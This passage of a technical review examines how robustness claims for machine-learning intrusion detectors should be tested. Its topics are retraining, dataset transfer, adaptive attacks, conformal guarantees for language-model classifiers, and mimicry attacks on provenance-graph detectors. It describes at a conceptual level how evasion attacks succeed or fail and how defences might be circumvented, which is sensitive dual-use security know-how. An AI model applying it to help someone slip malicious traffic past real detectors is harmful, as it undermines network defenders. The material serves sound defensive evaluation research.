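An attack may stop working when the operator retrains the detector, even if the features and type of model stay the same. elShehaby and Matrawy retrained two kinds of neural network and a support vector machine each day on a mixture of new and earlier data that contained no altered flows. The detectors' accuracy recovered against attacks that relied on gradients from before the retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that retraining moved the decision boundaries, so the old changes no longer pushed flows towards misclassification. But they didn't build new attacks against the retrained detectors, which may have been just as easy to evade with current gradients.

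The automotive study provides a more detailed comparison. It split the data from one car in two and trained the target detectors on one part and the attackers' surrogates on the other. When a surrogate and target have the same design, the test resembles an attack on a detector that has since been retrained on new data from the same car. The table shows the drop in detection rate, in percentage points, for two LSTM detectors. The attack method was DeepFool for false messages with random values. For the other two kinds of false message, it was a gradient attack that takes repeated small steps.

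| False messages | Detector | Attack built on the target | Attack built on the same design, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | Short LSTM | 60 | 21 |
| Random values | Long LSTM | 60 | 25 |
| Gradual change to a random value | Short LSTM | 46 | 13 |
| Gradual change to a random value | Long LSTM | 50 | 15 |
| Gradual change to zero | Short LSTM | 35 | 35 |
| Gradual change to zero | Long LSTM | 40 | 38 |

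For the first two kinds of message, training the detector on different data removed more than half of the attack's effect. One likely reason is that the attack stops as soon as an altered message evades the surrogate. Many altered messages therefore lie just beyond the surrogate's threshold, and a slightly different detector catches them.

The results for gradual change to zero are less reliable. Some altered messages were up to 17 points easier to detect than the originals, even though the average size of the change rounded to 0.00. Differences between the original and altered test messages could explain this better than the alteration. The researchers take such increases as a sign that an attacker with limited knowledge can make an attack easier to detect. Their results for replayed messages support that idea better. One detector, which checks each message separately, caught almost none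 of the exact replays but up to about 4% of replays after some alterations.

The study's largest fall in detection was 43 points when the attacker had separate data and 39 points when the attacker had the target's own training data. These maximums aren't comparable, because only the separate-data tests include surrogates with the same design as the target. They therefore don't show that an attacker can do better with separate data.

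Other evidence suggests that retraining may give little protection. Most of the altered rows that fooled one of Sheatsley and colleagues' neural networks also fooled the others, which were trained on separate data. How long an attack keeps working therefore depends on how much the new training data differs and how far the altered traffic lies beyond the old detector's decision boundary. An evaluator can check both by testing the old altered traffic on the retrained detector and then building a new attack against it.

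### On a different dataset

A weakness found on one dataset tends to appear on others, though its details change. Ghosh and colleagues trained decision trees on real water-treatment data and simulated water-distribution data, prepared in the same way. The trees caught 93% and 51% of the unaltered attacks, respectively, and none under the query attack. Zhang and colleagues tested on public datasets and then on a small laboratory network. In the laboratory test, the attacker knew 10% of the data and half the features, and detection of four kinds of attack fell from between 92% and 98% to between 5% and 16%.

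The automotive researchers' two datasets differ more. ReCAN contains real traffic from a car with artificial attacks added, while CarHacking contains attacks carried out on a moving vehicle under safety restrictions. All six detectors caught every unaltered CarHacking attack that the researchers used, but they missed many in ReCAN, especially replayed messages.

The choice of dataset changed which attacks worked. Several gradient methods lowered detection on ReCAN, but only DeepFool had any effect on CarHacking, where it reduced a simple autoencoder's detection rate by up to 85 points. The same autoencoder was among the weakest surrogates for attacking the LSTM detectors and others like them on ReCAN, but it was very effective on CarHacking. The researchers suggest that the signals in CarHacking are nearly constant and therefore easy to model.

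CANdito, a larger autoencoder that examines sequences of messages, kept some of its advantage across datasets. It was the only detector that no attack evaded on CarHacking, and on ReCAN its detection rate fell much less than the others' when the false messages contained random values. Its results on ReCAN were mixed for replayed messages. When these replaced normal messages, its detection rate fell by up to 24 points, more than any other detector's. When the attacker added them to the normal traffic, its rate fell by up to 21 points, while another detector's fell by up to 47. The ranking in Li's comparison of language models with LightGBM more clearly failed to carry over, since it reversed between datasets.

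## What a robustness claim may say

A robustness claim covers every attack that its threat model allows, so it is a claim about *D*\*, the detection rate under the strongest of those attacks. Giving the attacker more capabilities, such as access to the detector's scores, allows more attacks and can lower *D*\* but never raise it.

Claims for defences need particular care because adding a defence changes the detector, and an attack built for the undefended detector may fail only because it no longer fits. For example, Li's defence rounds every controllable feature to a multiple of 0.05. An attack designed without the rounding in mind can use its budget on changes that the rounding cancels. An attacker who knows about the rounding and has a budget of 0.05 can still shift a feature's rounded value by a full step, for instance by moving the feature from 0.52, which rounds to 0.50, to 0.54, which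 rounds to 0.55. An attack redesigned with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

### What image classifiers taught

Much of the case for adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of nine defences with redesigned attacks. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, defeated all thirteen defences it examined, even though their developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concluded that evaluators have to tune an attack to each defence by hand.

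The reasoning applies equally to intrusion detectors, since it depends only on a failed attack leaving better ones untried. The counts don't carry over, for two reasons. Both teams chose which defences to examine, so even for image classifiers their results aren't a failure rate for defences in general. Attackers can also usually change every pixel of an image, but on a network they control only some features and have to keep the malicious activity working.

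A change to an image has to be small enough for a person to overlook, but nobody looks at most network flows, so an attacker can change the traffic a lot as long as the attack still works. Testing a network detector only against small changes can therefore make it look safer than it is.

### A network design as a defence

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy ask whether a neural network's design can make it robust without any added defence. They ran about 2,200 experiments on a corrected version of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, varying the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features from 12 to 123, and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Attacks succeeded less often on networks with fewer layers, fewer features, or the ReLU activation function. But at two of the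 attack budgets, they succeeded more often on networks with 12 features than on networks with 30.

The researchers then compared a small ReLU network (one hidden layer, 30 features) with larger networks (four or five hidden layers, all 123 features). They had trained the larger networks on altered flows, a standard defence. At a budget of 0.5, the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on the small network and more than 50% of the time on the larger ReLU networks. On larger networks with two other activation functions, the attacks succeeded almost every time.

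The attacker in this study has a full copy of the network and uses three gradient attacks, one single-step and two multi-step. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a design that withstands such a well-informed attacker would be even more valuable in practice. This would follow if gradient attacks were the best the attacker could do, but their explanation for ReLU's success gives reason to doubt that they were. They say that ReLU's zero gradient for negative inputs causes gradient masking, so the attacks may have missed evasive changes.

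The explanation may be wrong, since gradient attacks work well on many image classifiers that use ReLU. Attacks that don't need the network's gradient would help settle the question. An evaluator could use the network's scores to search for adversarial inputs, or train a surrogate with a smoother activation function and follow its gradient. The study includes neither test, but it does report that attacks on the shallowest networks often considerably lowered confidence in the correct label without changing the predicted label, so a somewhat stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

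In the comparison, the small network also differs from the larger ones in depth, features and training, so the results can't show that a simple design can replace training on altered flows. Training the small network on altered flows might improve it further. If the budget caps each feature separately, an attack on 123 features can also change about four times as many values as an attack on 30, whereas a real attacker controls only some of them. Finally, elShehaby and Matrawy identified the best design using the same three attacks and dataset as in the comparison, which favours that design.

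The evidence supports choosing the small network over the larger ones if the threat is these three attacks on similar data. elShehaby and Matrawy say that the design reduces successful attacks without eliminating them, and they leave other datasets and realistic changes to traffic for future work.

### A guarantee that depends on the attacker

A mathematical guarantee has a threat model too. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, uses language models that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set should contain the correct label at least 95% of the time. The method, called conformal prediction, needs *n* labelled flows that the model did not train on. Each flow *x* with correct label *y* gets the score

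*s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the label. The method sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the threshold *q*. With 300 flows and a target of 95%, it uses the 286th. The set for a new flow then contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold:

*S*(*x*) = {*y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*}.

The guarantee holds for any model, but it requires the new flows to come from the same distribution as the *n* calibration flows, or at least to be interchangeable with them. An attacker who alters traffic breaks this condition. On CIC-IDS-2018, random changes to the controllable features reduced coverage, the share of sets that contained the correct label, to 36–39%.

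Li's remedy is to calibrate on flows with the same kind of random changes. The table shows how well this worked on CIC-IDS-2018 against different attackers.

| Attacker | Coverage after recalibration | Does the 95% guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random changes of the kind used in calibration | 95–97% | Yes |
| Tries 20 random changes and keeps the best one according to an XGBoost surrogate | Close to 95% | No |
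| Tries 20 random changes and keeps the best one according to the target's own score | 87–88% for LLaMA3-8B, 76–79% for Qwen3-8B | No |
| Follows the target's gradient or aims at the threshold | Not tested | No |

The surrogate attack still changed 66% to 72% of the labels that the models had originally got right. An evaluator who ran only this attack could have concluded that the recalibrated sets were safe from attackers who optimize their changes. But with the same number of tries, an attacker who could see the target model's scores lowered coverage to as much as 19 points below the intended level. Li concludes that access to these scores matters more than the number of tries or the attack's success rate.

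Li also proves a weaker guarantee for other attackers. Coverage is at least

1 − α − δ,

where α is the permitted error rate, here 0.05, and δ is a limit on how far the attack shifts the distribution of scores away from the one used in calibration. But a test can only show that δ is at least a certain size. The attack on Qwen3-8B shows that it can be at least 0.19, while the failure of the surrogate attack puts no limit on what a stronger attack could do.

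Even 95% coverage can be of little use when the prediction sets are large. On CIC-IDS-2018, the recalibrated sets contained 4.2 to 4.5 of the five possible labels on average, and a set with all five labels always includes the correct one. On HIKARI-2021, most sets contained a single label. Coverage needs to be reported with the average set size for the same reason that a detection rate needs to be reported with a false-positive rate.

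#### Removing the features an attacker can change

Li's other approach keeps the attacker's changes from reaching the model. The model uses only features that the attacker can't control, and the method excludes any feature computed from a controllable one. If the features are chosen correctly, even an attacker who knows the parameters and the threshold can't affect the result.

On RT-IoT2022, the attack that used the target's scores reduced the accuracy of ordinary models from over 99% to between 5% and 12%. The restricted models kept their original accuracy of 86% to 92%, so the protection lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic by 7 to 14 points. Removing the computed features as well was important, because the attack still lowered coverage by 0.5 to 1 point when Li removed only the controllable ones.

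None of the 180 attempts to attack the restricted models changed their input, because the study's rules didn't let the attack change the five features left in those models. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the rules describe a real attacker. A sender can extend one of the five features, the flow's duration, by sending more slowly. The other four describe the replies, which may depend on what the sender requests and which an attacker controls if they also run the server. The proof is exact for an attacker who can't influence these five features, but an evaluator would have to alter real traffic to find out which attackers that includes.

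### Reusing an attack on a new design

Detectors that monitor a single computer are a clear example of defences tested with attacks made for something else. Many of these detectors read a provenance graph, a record of which process interacted with which file, network connection or other process. The processes, files and connections are the graph's nodes, and the events between them, such as reads and writes, are its edges. The detectors learn what benign graphs look like and flag unusual nodes, edges or larger parts of the graph.

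Goyal, Han and colleagues developed mimicry attacks on provenance-graph detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). The attacks surround malicious activity with benign activity, so that the malicious part of the graph looks normal. Earlier detectors such as StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector were highly vulnerable. The developers of two newer detectors, ProvFusion and ProvAgent, have since run the published attack code on their own designs and reported that the designs are robust.

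#### ProvFusion

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProvFusion, a detector that checks whether each node's attributes or position in the graph are unusual and whether its interactions are plausible. Seven tests combine the three resulting scores, and the detector raises an alert if at least four tests flag the node.

Yang and colleagues expected the mimicry attack to fail because it imitates the overall shape of benign parts of a graph, while ProvFusion evaluates each node on local evidence. The table shows ProvFusion's results as the attack added more edges. The top row is its ordinary result on the CADETS-E3 dataset, which appears to be the one they attacked.

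| Edges added | Malicious nodes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

Yang and colleagues write that ProvFusion still detected every malicious node it had caught before the attack, but their figures show a loss of two. The attack had a larger effect on false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added edges created local inconsistencies that the detector picked up. An attack on a provenance graph can therefore also change how benign activity looks, whereas altering one malicious flow usually leaves benign flows unchanged. A robustness test on these graphs has to measure false alarms again after the attack.

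#### ProvAgent

Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, describe a detector that learns how each kind of program, file or network service normally behaves. It raises an alert if, for example, a process named as a web server behaves like a file-search tool. They ran the same attack code on CADETS-E3 and report that detection remained stable. Before the attack, the detector had caught 19 malicious nodes and missed 53, so stable detection here means it continued to catch a minority of them.

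Yan and colleagues attribute this result to the link between identity and behaviour. If an attacker adds benign activity that doesn't suit the program, the program looks more suspicious. This is a plausible explanation for why the attack fails, but it also points to a better attack that would add only activity that suits the program.

#### What the reused attack leaves untried

Running old attack code on a new detector amounts to a transfer test with the older detectors as surrogates. It shows that an attacker who simply downloads the code would gain little. But both teams' reasons for expecting robustness are reasons the attack doesn't fit their detectors, and the worse the fit, the less its failure shows about an attack made for them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on detectors of whole subgraphs aren't directly suitable for evaluating a design like theirs, and they describe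 adaptive attacks as the next challenge.

Such attacks seem worth trying. ProvFusion missed one of the 17 attack campaigns in its main evaluation, although nobody had adapted that campaign to evade it. One of the campaign's nodes scored about 0.98 out of 1 in all three views and still fell just below the threshold. ProvAgent raised false alarms because it confused programs that make nearly identical system calls, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which waits. An attacker might be able to keep scores below ProvFusion's thresholds or exploit the similarity between programs in ProvAgent, but only a new attack could show whether this is possible without breaking the malicious activity.

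Results for older detectors show how much the choice of attack matters. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which subgraph mimicry had little effect on detectors that judge individual nodes or edges, including ThreaTrace, MAGIC and FLASH. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests the same three detectors, and the MirGuard detector it introduces, against a different attack, which adds edges between malicious and benign nodes. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen malicious node gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

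| Detector | No attack | 10% attack rate | 50% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| MAGIC | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| FLASH | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| MirGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Judging nodes individually thus protected these detectors from one graph attack but not another. Sang and colleagues note that an attacker would struggle to make changes at the 50% rate unnoticed, so the 10% column is more realistic. The detectors' F1 scores fell more sharply, but some of those scores are higher than the published precision allows. For instance, ThreaTrace's F1 score can be at most 0.47 with a precision of 0.307, but the paper reports 0.489.

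MirGuard trains on graphs in which some edges have been added or removed and some nodes have swapped features, and the attacks make similar changes. Like Alatawi's defence, it may have become robust mainly to the kinds of change in its training data, so its lead may not hold against other attacks. MirGuard detects anomalies by measuring how far a node lies from clusters of normal behaviour, and Sang and colleagues didn't design an attack around that method.

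Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban argue that many existing evasion methods hide malicious activity among frequent benign events, and largely do not account for newer detectors that also use the meaning and order of events. This supports the expectation that older attacks will do worse against newer detectors, and it makes the failure of those attacks weak evidence of robustness.

The claims for ProvFusion and ProvAgent also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the computer's logs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of host-based detection, explains that a mimicry attack leaves a true record of what happened, while an attacker who deletes or falsifies records can mislead even a detector that analyzes them correctly. According to the survey, most provenance detectors address tampering only by excluding it from the threat model.

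### Testing with both adversaries

An evaluation can combine a shared-example attack with attacks made for each detector. Researchers already recommend or use several parts of this approach, while other parts are inferences from the evidence on search gaps and surrogates.

| Part of the evaluation | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's access to training data, features, model and feedback, and where the attacker makes changes | Framework in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* |
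| Set every detector to the same false-positive rate | Practice of Zaro and of Li, Akil and Bertino |
| Include random changes of the same size as a control | Zaro and Li ran such tests; making them standard is an inference |
| Give all detectors the same altered inputs, made on surrogates from each family of detectors | Inference from the bias of single surrogates |
| Attack each detector with the strongest feasible methods, including one designed around its defence | Recommendation of Tramèr and colleagues |
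| Count an input as caught only if the detector catches every altered version | Inference; Simonetto and colleagues combine attacks in a similar way |
| Spend any remaining effort on the detector that is ahead | Inference from the effect of unequal search gaps |

The strongest feasible method may be a combination of gradient and query attacks for a neural network, or an exact search for a tree ensemble. If the detector has a defence, the evaluator should work out why the defence is supposed to stop attacks, then design an attack for which that reason doesn't apply. Against the small ReLU network, this would mean attacking without its gradient, and against ProvAgent, adding only activity that suits each program.

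The evaluator should report the shared result and the worst result side by side, because they can support different choices. The following detection rates are invented and assume a false-positive rate of 1% for both detectors.

| | Detector G | Detector H |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malicious flows | 98% | 96% |
| Random changes | 97% | 95% |
| Shared attack, lowest rate for any surrogate | 91% | 82% |
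| All attacks, including those made for the detector | 40% | 71% |
| Proven minimum | None | 68% |

Detector G did better against the shared attack, but H is certainly more robust within this budget, because its proven minimum of 68% is higher than the 40% measured for G. An organization that builds its own detector, keeps it private and uses it only to raise alerts might reasonably give more weight to the result against the shared attack. The worst result matters more for a commercial product that an attacker could buy.

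These numbers mean little without the test conditions. The report should give the budget and the scale of the features, the surrogates and their training data, the number of queries or steps, and the false-positive rate. It should also define a successful attack and specify whether the altered inputs came from real traffic or activity. If an attack required too many resources to run, the report should name it so that readers don't assume the detector withstood it.

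With these details, even a bold claim can become an accurate one. elShehaby and Matrawy conclude of their small network that "The architecture itself is the defense." Their evidence supports a narrower version:

On a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, three gradient attacks succeeded on average less than 30% of the time against a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 30 features. They succeeded more than 50% of the time against ReLU networks with four or five hidden layers and 123 features, even though the larger networks had trained on altered flows. The attacker had a full copy of each network and could move each numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation. Any wrong label counted as a success, the comparison did not fix a false-positive rate, and the attacks altered feature rows instead of real traffic. The study did not test gradient-free attacks.
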